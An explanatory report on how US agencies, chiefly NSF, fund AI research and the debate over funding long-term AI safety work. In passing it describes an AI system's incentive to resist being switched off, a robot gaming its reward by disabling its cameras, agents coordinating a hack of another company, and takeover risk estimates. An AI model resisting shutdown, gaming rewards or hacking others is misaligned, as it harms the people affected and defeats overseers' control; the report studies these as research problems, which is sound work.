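# US federal funding for AI safety research: the National Science Foundation and speculative long-term work

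## How US agencies pay for AI research

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government agency that pays for basic research outside medicine. It runs no laboratories and gives money, mostly as grants, to universities, whose professors think up the projects and carry them out. *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, calls it a major source of federal support for university research. NSF has funded work on artificial intelligence since the early 1960s, when the field was a few years old. For most of that time it funded almost no research on how to keep very advanced AI systems from doing serious damage, and people still disagree about whether it should have.

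That neglected subject is usually called long-term AI safety. It is research meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems much more capable than those that exist when the research is done. One problem is how to design a system that lets its operators switch it off. A system that plans competently and can foresee being switched off would have reason to resist, because staying on helps it achieve almost any objective. A researcher working on this problem in 2010 had no such system to experiment on, and had to use mathematics, thought experiments and toy models in the hope that the conclusions would later apply to real systems.

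Making today's products reliable is different from long-term research. An engineer who wants a car's vision software to recognize a stop sign under snow can test the existing software, count the errors, change something and count again. The two kinds of work overlap. Whether a question counts as long-term depends on the date of the research, so it can later become ordinary engineering once it applies to real systems. A funding agency cares about the evidence an applicant can put in a proposal, and a long-term question offers much less of it at the start.

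### NSF, its computing directorate and the AI budget

Congress gave NSF about $8.8 billion for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. Eight directorates, each covering a group of fields, spend most of it. One of them, the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), funds most of NSF's core AI research. Its share that year was $933 million, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

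CISE reorganized over the winter of 2025–26. According to the University of Florida's *NSF Announces Reorganization* (2026), it now groups its programs by theme instead of by division, under headings such as Software and Systems Foundations or Human-Centered Computing and Education. Most AI work belongs under Computing and AI Foundations. NSF's *Computing and AI Foundations* describes the aim as building "reliable, efficient, secure and trustworthy computing systems", and lists machine learning, computer vision, human language technologies, databases and the theory of algorithms among the subjects the agency supports. That wording could cover safety research, though it does not single out systems more advanced than today's.

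NSF reports different figures for its AI spending in different places. On its public AI page, *Super Intelligence*, NSF says it spends over $700 million a year. In its budget request, NSF lists $965 million for fiscal 2025 and requests $655 million for 2027, but notes that the AI figure may overlap with other topics. A project that uses machine learning to design new alloys, for example, might well count as both AI and materials research.

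The $700 million is more than the whole CISE budget, which also pays for networks, databases and theory unrelated to AI. A fair part of the "AI" money must therefore come from other directorates. NSF's total also includes education and workforce programs, shared computing facilities, and the use of AI in farming, manufacturing and health. The 2027 plan lists "interpretability, control and robustness" as one of about a dozen research topics. The $700 million is therefore a poor starting point for estimating what the government spends on AI safety, because safety research may receive only a small share of it.

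### The name change of September 2026

The words "artificial intelligence" have mostly gone from that public page. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told executive agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order's new term covers exactly the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and that agencies need not revise older regulations, contracts or grants. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to consider. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the existing legal definition, which includes any machine-based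 system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, and so would include a spam filter.

"Superintelligence" already had a meaning in the AI industry, where, as Giella notes, it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Long-term safety researchers worry about that sort of system, but a federal "SI" grant in late 2026 may have nothing to do with it. Agencies also use the new term inconsistently. Giella found the Energy Department announcing awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, while half the projects on its list still had "AI" in their names. NSF's National AI Research Institutes keep their name, and the link on the agency's page for finding SI funding still runs a search for "artificial intelligence". The older term, "artificial intelligence", is better for searching, and this report uses it from here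 on.

### One proposal, from solicitation to award

A computer scientist at a state university who wants three years of support to work on the off-switch question would first look for a solicitation, a published call for proposals that sets the topic, rules, budget and deadline. The main solicitation from NSF's computing directorate (CISE) is *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), which offers up to $280 million a year for up to 600 awards.

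NSF's Future CoRe has eleven programs, none with safety in its name. The best fit for a safety researcher is Robust Intelligence, which covers research to understand and build intelligent systems for complex, realistic settings. If the work relies heavily on theory, the applicant can also name the Algorithmic Foundations program in the proposal's title, and staff from both programs will consider it. Target dates fall in September and February each year. No one may appear on more than two Future CoRe proposals in any twelve months, and NSF returns any extra ones without reviewing them.

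Broad calls like this one are likely to matter more in future. In a February briefing, NSF (2026) reported that it was cutting the number of its solicitations from more than 200 to 100 or fewer.

NSF caps a Future CoRe project at $1 million over four years, but a typical one gets $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, and the agency discourages budgets above $300,000 in any single year. Across all of NSF, the median research grant in fiscal 2025 was about $154,000 a year, and grants lasted three years on average. After the university takes its overhead, a grant of that size supports perhaps one or two doctoral students and part of a professor's summer salary.

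The university is the formal applicant and submits the proposal through a government website. It goes to a program officer, the NSF staff member who will manage it. Program officers are scientists or engineers, and some are "rotators", academics on loan from their universities for a few years. Zhang (2026) reports that NSF has moved its rotators out of supervisory posts. The officer first checks that the proposal fits the call for proposals. NSF can return proposals that don't fit, and since December 2025 it can also return those with too little information to review properly.

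The program officer then picks reviewers. Applicants may suggest names or list people they would rather avoid, but the officer decides. This choice matters more for unusual topics, because experts are much harder to find in a field with few professors than in computer vision.

The Future CoRe call, written before a rule change, gives the usual number of outside reviewers as three to ten. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a full proposal now needs only two reviews, and one can come from NSF's own staff. The old minimum was three, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, and the new rules also made panels optional. The University of Utah tells its researchers that the changes were meant to give program officers more flexibility and distribute 2026 funds faster. NSF's *FY 2027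 Budget Request* web page lists 197,242 reviews of 43,532 proposals in fiscal 2025, or about four and a half per proposal.

Each reviewer writes comments and gives one of five ratings: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair or Poor. "Good" officially means that a proposal is worthy of support, but NSF turns down most of the proposals it receives, and one that no reviewer rates above Good will usually be rejected.

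Often the reviewers then meet as a panel, in person or by video, and work through a batch of proposals in a day or two. They debate the proposals, group them roughly by competitiveness, and write a short summary for each one. The University of Arizona lists several alternatives to panels, including written reviews alone, internal review, and joint review by two programs. CISE ran 390 panels and handled 8,723 proposals in fiscal 2017, according to NSF (2018). If every proposal had gone to a panel, each panel would have reviewed about 22.

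The panel advises the program officer, who recommends an award or a rejection and has real room for judgment. Officers consider the whole set of projects they fund, including, in NSF's words, "different approaches to significant research and education questions". An officer can pass over a safe proposal with high ratings for a riskier one that might open up a new area. EAGER grants can fund small, untested ideas without any outside review. The National Science Board (2026), which sets NSF's policy, concluded in February 2026 that program officers are critical and should have the power to shape their portfolios.

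A more senior manager, who was the division director under the old structure, then has to agree. A separate grants office checks the budget and the legal terms, and only an official from that office can commit the government's money. NSF tries to tell applicants the outcome within six months. All applicants receive the full text of their reviews, without the reviewers' names.

This last stage may soon take longer. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, reports that draft rules from July 2026 would have senior leadership further review funding recommendations, and would let NSF end a grant early because the agency's priorities had changed. NSF also has fewer people to do the work. In February 2026 it had 65 percent of the staff it had a year before, according to Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*.

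NSF estimates that it funded 18 percent of research grant proposals across the agency in fiscal 2025, about 5,800 out of 32,200. For CISE alone, NSF's 2018 figures show 1,819 awards in fiscal 2017, a success rate of 21 percent. The CISE rate may well have changed since then, but both figures put our applicant's chances at about one in five. At those odds, lukewarm reviews are enough for a proposal to fail.

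### What reviewers have to judge

NSF calls the whole procedure merit review. It judges proposals on *intellectual merit* (the potential to advance knowledge) and *broader impacts* (the potential to benefit society). A proposal must address both, and strength on one does not make up for weakness on the other. A solicitation can add criteria, but Future CoRe's does not.

Under each criterion reviewers consider the same five questions, which NSF sets out in the solicitation. In slightly shortened form:

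1. What could the project do to advance knowledge, within its own field or across fields (for intellectual merit), or to benefit society (for broader impacts)?
2. How far does it explore creative, original or potentially transformative ideas?
3. Is the plan well reasoned, well organized and based on a sound rationale, and does it include a way to assess success?
4. How well qualified is the person, team or organization?
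5. Does the applicant have the resources to do the work?

NSF's broader impacts criterion covers many kinds of benefit, including better science teaching, public understanding of science, national security and economic competitiveness. The benefit can come from the research itself or from activities around it, so a professor with a very abstract project can meet the criterion with a summer course for schoolteachers.

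The third question is easy to answer for the earlier stop-sign proposal, which will have succeeded if the error rate in snow falls. Success is harder to define for the off-switch proposal because nobody has the machine in question. The researchers could promise a theorem about an idealized agent, which is a definite result, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the theorem is relevant to systems that someone might actually build. The fourth question can also be hard to answer if the field is so new that few people have a record in it.

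Speculative work is likely to do better on the second question, since a new problem tends to look original. A reviewer who thinks such machines are coming could also rate the benefit to society very highly. NSF sets no fixed weights for the five questions, so a lot depends on which ones the reviewers care about most. In its 2026 review, the National Science Board judged the two criteria appropriate.

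### Bigger awards: the National AI Research Institutes

NSF usually gives grants for single projects, but it also funds much larger groups. The main example in AI is the National AI Research Institutes program, which began in fiscal 2019. Each institute is a team from several universities, led by one of them, that works on a shared theme for about five years. Institutes also train students and often partner with companies or other agencies.

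In its 2025 round NSF, together with Capital One and Intel, put $100 million into five institutes and a hub to connect the network. The average of nearly $17 million each is about 20 to 30 times a typical Future CoRe grant. Cornell leads an institute on discovering new materials, Illinois leads one on designing molecules, and the University of Texas at Austin leads one on the foundations of machine learning. Colorado's institute develops AI partners for groups of schoolchildren. Brown's works on AI assistants that are "safer, more effective, and better able to adapt" to the people using them.

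Three of the five were renewals from the first group, announced in 2020, so a successful institute can expect closer to ten years of funding than the three or four of an ordinary grant. That would suit a slow theoretical subject, but NSF chooses the themes before anyone applies. In the 2025 round, the institute closest to safety is Brown's, which studies assistants of a kind people already use. In its 2027 budget request, NSF plans to put new money into AI for science and the overlap between AI and quantum computing. The request also describes Tech Labs, another departure from the project grant, in which full-time teams are paid as they reach milestones.

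### DARPA, NIST and CAISI

NSF mostly waits for researchers to propose ideas, while at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, program managers choose the problems. A manager, usually hired for only a few years, picks a problem, argues for it inside the agency and gets a budget to work on it. The manager then publishes a call describing the capability wanted, chooses several teams from universities and companies, and signs agreements with them that set tasks and milestones. Most programs run for a few years in phases, and a team that misses its targets in one phase may not get into the next.

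Before a DARPA program starts, its manager has to answer a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s. The manager has to explain what the program is trying to do, in plain language; how people do it today and what limits them; what is new in the approach; who would care if it worked; what the risks, cost and schedule are; and what midterm and final "exams" will check for success. These questions overlap somewhat with NSF's five, which professors answer to satisfy reviewers from their own field. The DARPA manager has to satisfy the agency's leadership, and professors then have to fit the manager's plan.

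One convinced program manager could do more for our applicant's off-switch question than a dozen sympathetic reviewers, because the manager can create a program around it and bring in people who had never thought about it. But if no manager is interested, there may be little to apply to. Somebody would also have to turn the question into a test that a team can pass or fail within a few years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's measurement laboratory. It develops accurate ways to measure things and publishes standards and guidelines that companies mostly follow by choice. Its best-known AI publication is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems.

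The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. The government set it up as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test advanced models for capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and work with companies on how to run such tests. NIST does give some grants, but a professor would not normally go to NIST or CAISI for three years of student salaries. Their work also leans toward existing systems, because they can only test models that have already been built.

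DARPA and NSF have a joint program, AI Forge, for university research on AI safety topics, which they developed with CAISI. No similar program existed for most of the period in dispute, and an NSF panel would most likely have reviewed the proposal of an academic who had a long-term safety question and no private funder.

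## The view that long-term safety work was not ready for public grants

In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that NSF would soon fund this kind of work. He had co-written a leading AI textbook and was already worried about very advanced systems. He spoke to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into the social effects of AI research. According to GiveWell's notes, which are not a transcript, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he saw the lack of a technical framework as the key obstacle to research on AI risk. He thought money from NSF or DARPA was "conceivable but unlikely" until researchers had one.

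The best defense of NSF's record builds on that remark. NSF chooses among tens of thousands of proposals a year, and its reviewers need some agreement about what a problem is, which methods apply and what would count as progress. If long-term safety research had no such agreement in 2014, NSF was right to spend its money elsewhere.

### Russell's missing framework

Russell's own examples illustrate what was missing. A researcher who wants a machine to make acceptable decisions by itself could write a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome so that the machine can pick the best one. Russell thought it was unclear how anyone could write such a formula without the risk that the machine would do something unacceptable. The researcher could instead train the machine with rewards, but somebody still has to define when the machine earns a reward, and a bad definition causes the same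 trouble as a bad formula.

Mathematical proof has the same problem. In theory, a powerful enough theorem-prover (software that checks whether a statement follows logically from others) could determine whether a superintelligent agent's design was safe. But it would need a precise definition of "safe", and Russell said experts disagreed about whether anyone could write one. Without such a definition, an applicant in 2014 had no agreed way to show that a theorem captured what people meant by safety.

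Russell suggested addressing this problem in stages. About a dozen researchers would first go on a retreat for one or two weeks to create a framework. They would then probably need a few years to publish it and get some useful technical results. After that, the field might be able to move to a research program fully funded by agencies such as DARPA or NSF. Counting from 2014, the first serious public money would come around 2017 or 2018.

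He also named other barriers. Many people knew the subject from science fiction, or from a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. AI experts sometimes took talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. No single international body offered guidelines for designing highly intelligent systems. Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues in AI, the community from which NSF draws its reviewers, weren't interested in long-term impacts.

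Russell thought the risks already needed attention and that the case for putting off the subject had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because progress had sped up and companies could earn billions from small improvements. "Conceivable but unlikely" was his forecast of what NSF and DARPA would do, not a defense of it, so anyone who uses it to justify what they did needs a further argument.

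### What other AI researchers thought

Part of that argument comes from Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), describe the risks from very advanced AI as "probably not a significant concern" for the next 20 to 40 years. Mitchell ranked them below computer viruses and the handling of private data.

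His reason was that criminals gain from writing more damaging viruses, so some will, whereas few researchers have any reason to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run, if systems became so complicated that people no longer understood their behavior and one of them were somehow motivated to hide what it was doing. He thought it would make sense for AI researchers to think about such questions "at least a little bit".

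An agency that rejects about four in five proposals could reasonably take Mitchell's ranking as grounds for rejecting long-term safety work. But the ranking has a weakness, because Russell's worry did not depend on anyone wanting a dangerous machine. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build more capable machines, and greater capability could make them dangerous.

Mitchell had also served on the panel that did the most to set out the field's opinion. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers in the US, set up the panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members. The co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel met in California in February 2009, after months of discussion by email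 and phone.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs' interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control. The panel was just as doubtful about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design successively more intelligent computers. The subgroup on the topic wanted to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. According to Russell, the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to be of present concern, but the interim report puts more emphasis on the outcomes being unlikely.

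Horvitz and Selman chose the Asilomar conference center partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. Their comparison of that field with AI supports the case for waiting. The biologists could already modify genetic material, and their field was moving fast. AI researchers in 2009 had no similar capability and openly described progress as somewhat disappointing.

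But the panel's members did think more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely one was. They also recommended investing in defenses against malware that learns and reasons, although the chairs knew of no existing examples. So the panel did not treat a lack of examples as a reason to wait. It seems to have judged AI malware a more likely threat than loss of control, a judgment about probability that new evidence could change.

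Horvitz later helped start a longer inquiry, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) expected the harm from delays in using beneficial AI to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had about AI. He still included loss of control in a list of 18 sample topics and asked what kind of research would help. By his reasoning, the research could be useful to skeptics too, since it could show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or else give guidance on how to make them less likely.

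### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. NSF had a seat on the subcommittee that developed it. The report's cover letter called it very unlikely that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years.

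The council then argued that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the danger is real. In its view, the best preparation is to work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This work would be worth doing even if the danger were imaginary.

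The council had reasons to distrust predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put human-level AI about 20 years away. The council also described machine learning as often "as much art as science" and not yet a mature branch of engineering. At one of its workshops, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, recommended a method that works only for systems that already exist. He said the most effective way to avoid unintended outcomes was extensive testing, which meant listing the bad things that could happen and designing a test for each.

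Several outside groups made similar arguments when the White House asked for comments. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints some of the 161 responses. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on long-term safety and so has a stake in the subject, but its selection includes critics. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another scientific society, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. It said that exaggerated optimism and pessimism about AI were both harmful, and warned that disappointed hopes could lead to a backlash against AI research. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that officials should not use alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify.

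AAAI's response is harder to classify. It said that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but it also said that research on making AI safer and more robust was urgent, and it asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It saw losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. A funding agency could follow AAAI's advice without funding any work on machines much more capable than people.

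How strongly the 2016 report supports NSF depends on whether ordinary safety research also covers the long-term problems, as it does for some of them. The council quoted a list from a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which uses a cleaning robot as its example. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras. A student can study that in a simple simulation, and the lesson may apply to far more capable systems. Lessons about the off-switch problem transfer less easily, because a weak system doesn't understand that its operators might switch it off. The council also told the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research, since companies were unlikely to pay for it.

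### The House Science Committee's letter

By December 2023 companies were selling powerful chatbots to the public, and the complaint had shifted to the quality of AI safety research. Leaders of both parties on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote about it to NIST, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI. They said that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not been improved by answering outside experts' criticism. Researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. Some kept their evidence secret or gave none for their claims.

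The research institute Data & Society shared the concern. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (Oduro, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) cited the letter for the point that AI safety tools and methods are contested and "lack scientific validity". The institute wanted NIST to build agreement on methods with a sound empirical basis.

The letter is evidence that Russell's framework was still incomplete almost ten years after he described the need for one. But it covers all of AI safety, including tests of publicly available chatbots, so the weaknesses it describes were not limited to speculative work. The committee's leaders expected NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and did not ask it to withhold money. Meeting those standards would mean more outside review and more published data, which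 public grants can require.

### Is a missing framework a reason to wait?

Developing a framework takes research. Researchers have to define the terms, find a version of the problem simple enough to analyze, and show that the results are relevant to the harder version. Basic research agencies fund this kind of work in other subjects. If NSF funds a subject only once it has a framework, someone else has to pay for the framework, and Russell's plan leaves open who would fund the work in the few years between the retreat and the first results.

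Defenders of the agency can reply that a program officer can't commission a framework from people who have no idea what it would look like. A large program opened too early would attract applicants who relabel their existing work, and reviewers who disagree about what the problem is would struggle to judge them fairly. This argument seems right for a program of tens of millions of dollars but is much less convincing for small grants. A retreat for a dozen researchers would probably have cost less than one year of a median NSF grant, and the agency already had EAGER grants for small, untested ideas.

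A separate objection was that the work might be premature. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder that now operates as Coefficient Giving, raised this objection in its 2015 assessment *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, although it went on to support the field. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Others might do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand, and the early work could turn out to be redundant or inefficient.

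Open Philanthropy had two main arguments against this view. The first was that advanced AI might arrive sooner than expected. In one survey, many researchers gave a 10 percent chance that within ten years machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The second was that a mature research effort can take many years to build, so a funder that waits for clear danger may find too few trained people. This argument is especially strong for NSF, which pays for the training of doctoral students.

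The 2016 White House report also gives evidence against relying on a "decades away" forecast. It cited a review in which technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. If so, the government had little basis for confidence that it could safely wait 20 years. Under that much uncertainty, a small investment made more sense than a crash program or no investment. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, and one percent of that would have been $11 million.

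### When the conditions were met

Much of what Russell asked for happened quickly and without NSF. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, which was larger and less focused than the retreat he had in mind. A document on research priorities followed. The institute then called for proposals, using a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, and received about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million, according to Open Philanthropy. The call also covered law, economics and education, and the number of applications doesn't measure their quality. But the response shows that many researchers were willing to write proposals on the subject when funding was available.

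By 2016 there were technical papers to build on. In its response to the White House, reprinted by MIRI, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford named four "shovel ready" topics and cited published work on each:

- *Scalable oversight*: keeping a learning system's behavior on track when people can rarely check it.
- *Interruptibility*: removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it.
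- *Reward hacking*: preventing a system from earning its reward through an unintended shortcut.
- *Value learning*: working out what people want without asking them directly, even when they are not perfectly rational.

The institute had worked with Google DeepMind on interruptibility, or the off-switch problem. By late 2016, an applicant for NSF money could cite a mathematical treatment of the problem and propose to extend it, whereas an applicant in 2010 would have had to invent the subject in the proposal.

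The field's standing improved more slowly. AAAI published a new report on 17 topics in AI in March 2025, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The members listed in AAAI (2025) include Horvitz, Selman and several others from the 2009 panel, as well as Russell, who was not on that panel. The field still has no single framework. MIRI's program relied on formal logic and philosophy, while other researchers started from machine learning. The House letter suggests that the definitions were still unsettled in 2023.

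NSF opened an AI safety grant program that year, nine years after Russell's conversation and about seven years after papers on the four topics had appeared. The argument that the field lacked a framework is fairly strong for the period up to 2014, at least as an argument against a dedicated program, but it explains the years after 2016 much less well.

### How speculative the work is in 2026

A proposal is speculative if nobody can yet check its problem, its method or its payoff against existing systems or results. The problem is now much easier to check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an August report for the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of another company over several days. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated,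 ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would try to find out why the agents acted as they did and how training led to that behavior. A professor could put those questions in a grant proposal today and name the records needed to answer them.

AI systems have also come much closer to those that long-term researchers worried about. In 2016 the White House report described "a broad chasm" between existing AI and general intelligence. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a test built on freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 percent of the jobs acceptably in late 2025, and around 40 percent a year later.

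Those figures come from lectures Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. He later led safety work at CAISI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warns of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, meaning they would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. That period ends in 2029, five years before the earliest date in Mitchell's forecast.

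But Christiano also says that he has no quantitative model of the risk and no set of similar past events to compare it with, so any number is a subjective opinion. He puts the risk at about 50 percent if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way, and he hopes for much better odds than that. Infobae notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. The Niskanen Center's 2016 objection that nobody could quantify the risk still holds for takeover itself, though researchers can now count and study smaller failures.

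The methods are less settled than the problem. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano expects training from human feedback to break down at some point and thinks it is unclear which alternatives will work. He puts the chance that his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, will succeed closer to 10 percent than to 50. His career is some evidence that early work is not bound to be redundant. The Future of Humanity Institute cited a 2016 paper of his under scalable oversight, and he later helped develop a technique at OpenAI, without a federal grant, that companies used in their chatbots.

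The eventual benefit of long-term safety work is the hardest part to check. A method that controls the agents of 2026 may fail on much more capable ones, and researchers can't test it on those until someone builds them. Secrecy also makes this harder, as the House committee complained in 2023. According to Christiano's account in Infobae, three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish their results. An NSF reviewer would have no way to examine those results.

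## The view that the National Science Foundation should fund it

Two months after speaking to Russell, the charity evaluator GiveWell spoke to Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University. Dietterich had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, which he found interesting but short on concrete results. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) reports that he thought it would be good, in the long run, to interest NSF in funding AI safety research.

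Dietterich said that AI researchers already accepted safety as a legitimate subject, but that funding agencies tended to care more about improving the basic capabilities of AI systems. His example was work by Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld at the University of Washington on whether a machine could follow something like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They found that this would be quite difficult because the machine has to decide whether a law applies to a particular action, including one that might injure somebody only indirectly.

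Dietterich expected research grants to make more academics want to study safety. In Russell's plan, a small group would create a framework first and public money would follow, but Dietterich's remark suggests that the money could also come first. Professors choose problems partly by what they can get funded, so an agency that waits for a field to form before funding it may be part of the reason it doesn't. He conceded that safety proposals might be difficult to evaluate.

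Ideally, he said, NSF would fund the work jointly through CISE, a key funder of AI research for the previous 25 years, and the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences. He doubted that AI researchers could answer safety questions alone, just as the engineers who developed jet propulsion may not have been the best people to predict whether others would use it for speed records or for bombers. In the off-switch problem, for example, a mathematician can work out when a machine would have a reason to resist, but it takes a psychologist or an economist to study whether operators under commercial pressure would press the switch.

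Dietterich saw no evidence that a runaway chain of self-improvement was likely, and noted that most intelligent systems of the time could not run indefinitely. One assistant he had worked on for DARPA filled its disk drives in about a week. So his case for NSF money doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. But the near-term questions he wanted people to discuss were about self-driving cars and medical devices that keep learning after approval, and a grant program that followed his description could have spent its whole budget on those.

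### Why companies would pay for too little

The usual argument for public funding is that knowledge about safety is a public good. Economists use that term for something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid.

Suppose a company could spend $10 million to find a way of stopping AI systems from deceiving their operators. The method would be worth $100 million in total to everyone affected by such systems, but the company would receive only $5 million of that, through fewer accidents and more loyal customers. The other $95 million would go to rival developers who copied the method, their customers, and bystanders. In this invented example, the company would lose $5 million on research whose total benefit is ten times its cost.

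Long-term work makes the problem worse because its benefits arrive late. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, quotes an earlier finding that the time from first concept to successful market "is often measured in decades". Its examples include deep learning, which took more than 30 years to pay off. Few companies can wait that long, especially when the same researchers could be improving next year's product. According to NITRD, the government set up the task force behind the plan in 2016 to define federal priorities in AI, especially in areas that industry was unlikely to address.

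A company could capture more of the benefit by keeping the method secret, but most of the social value would disappear, because the next dangerous system might come from a developer who had never heard of the method. University researchers have the opposite incentive, because their careers depend on publishing. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, which they can't do with unpublished results such as METR's findings from Anthropic.

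Companies do pay for some safety work, because customers prefer chatbots that follow instructions, and training from human feedback made chatbots better products. The shortfall in company funding should be largest for failures that don't yet lose companies sales, which fairly describes most long-term problems in 2014.

The argument also doesn't single out NSF, since a foundation or DARPA can pay for a public good too. NSF can add doctoral training and grantees who routinely publish. Because nearly everything NSF funds is a public good, a program officer would still have to decide whether AI safety deserves the money more than earthquake science or number theory. Supporters therefore also have to argue that the subject is unusually neglected for its importance. Dietterich's remark about the agencies' preferences supports the part about neglect.

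### Academic demand in 2015

The Future of Life Institute's grant competition was an early test of Dietterich's prediction that grants would draw academics in. Its call for proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015) offered about $6 million to researchers at universities and other nonprofits for projects of up to three years. The institute said the subject was a departure from the field's earlier work on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose".

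The Future of Life Institute gave applicants short notice but received about 300 applications for $100 million, a response it called overwhelming. It invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. In July it announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. About one applicant in eight won, a lower success rate than NSF's.

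Some of the projects were clearly about systems that did not exist yet:

- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed toy models of the problems that superintelligent systems might raise.
- Paul Christiano wanted a system to do what its human operator would have chosen if the operator had been involved. It would have to avoid predicting the operator wrongly, and the operator would need help overseeing tasks too complex for a person to judge alone.
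- Seth Baum planned to use fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to trace how a failure could come about, to map the ways people might build artificial superintelligence.

Other projects were closer to what a CISE panel sees every year. Alex Aiken proposed software with formal proofs that its reasoning obeyed the laws of probability. Owain Evans aimed to infer people's preferences from their choices, even when they plan badly or procrastinate. Dietterich won a grant for work on "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. His system would detect unexpected changes, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most useful one, and ask people for help. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research center on AI strategy.

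Max Tegmark, the institute's president, exaggerated when he told reporters, according to the Malay Mail (2015), that all earlier investment had gone into making systems more intelligent. Dietterich had told GiveWell a year earlier that the military paid for some research on machines that consult a human operator when a decision is difficult. Francesca Rossi, one of the winners and president of a major international AI conference body, claimed only that the program filled a gap among international funders.

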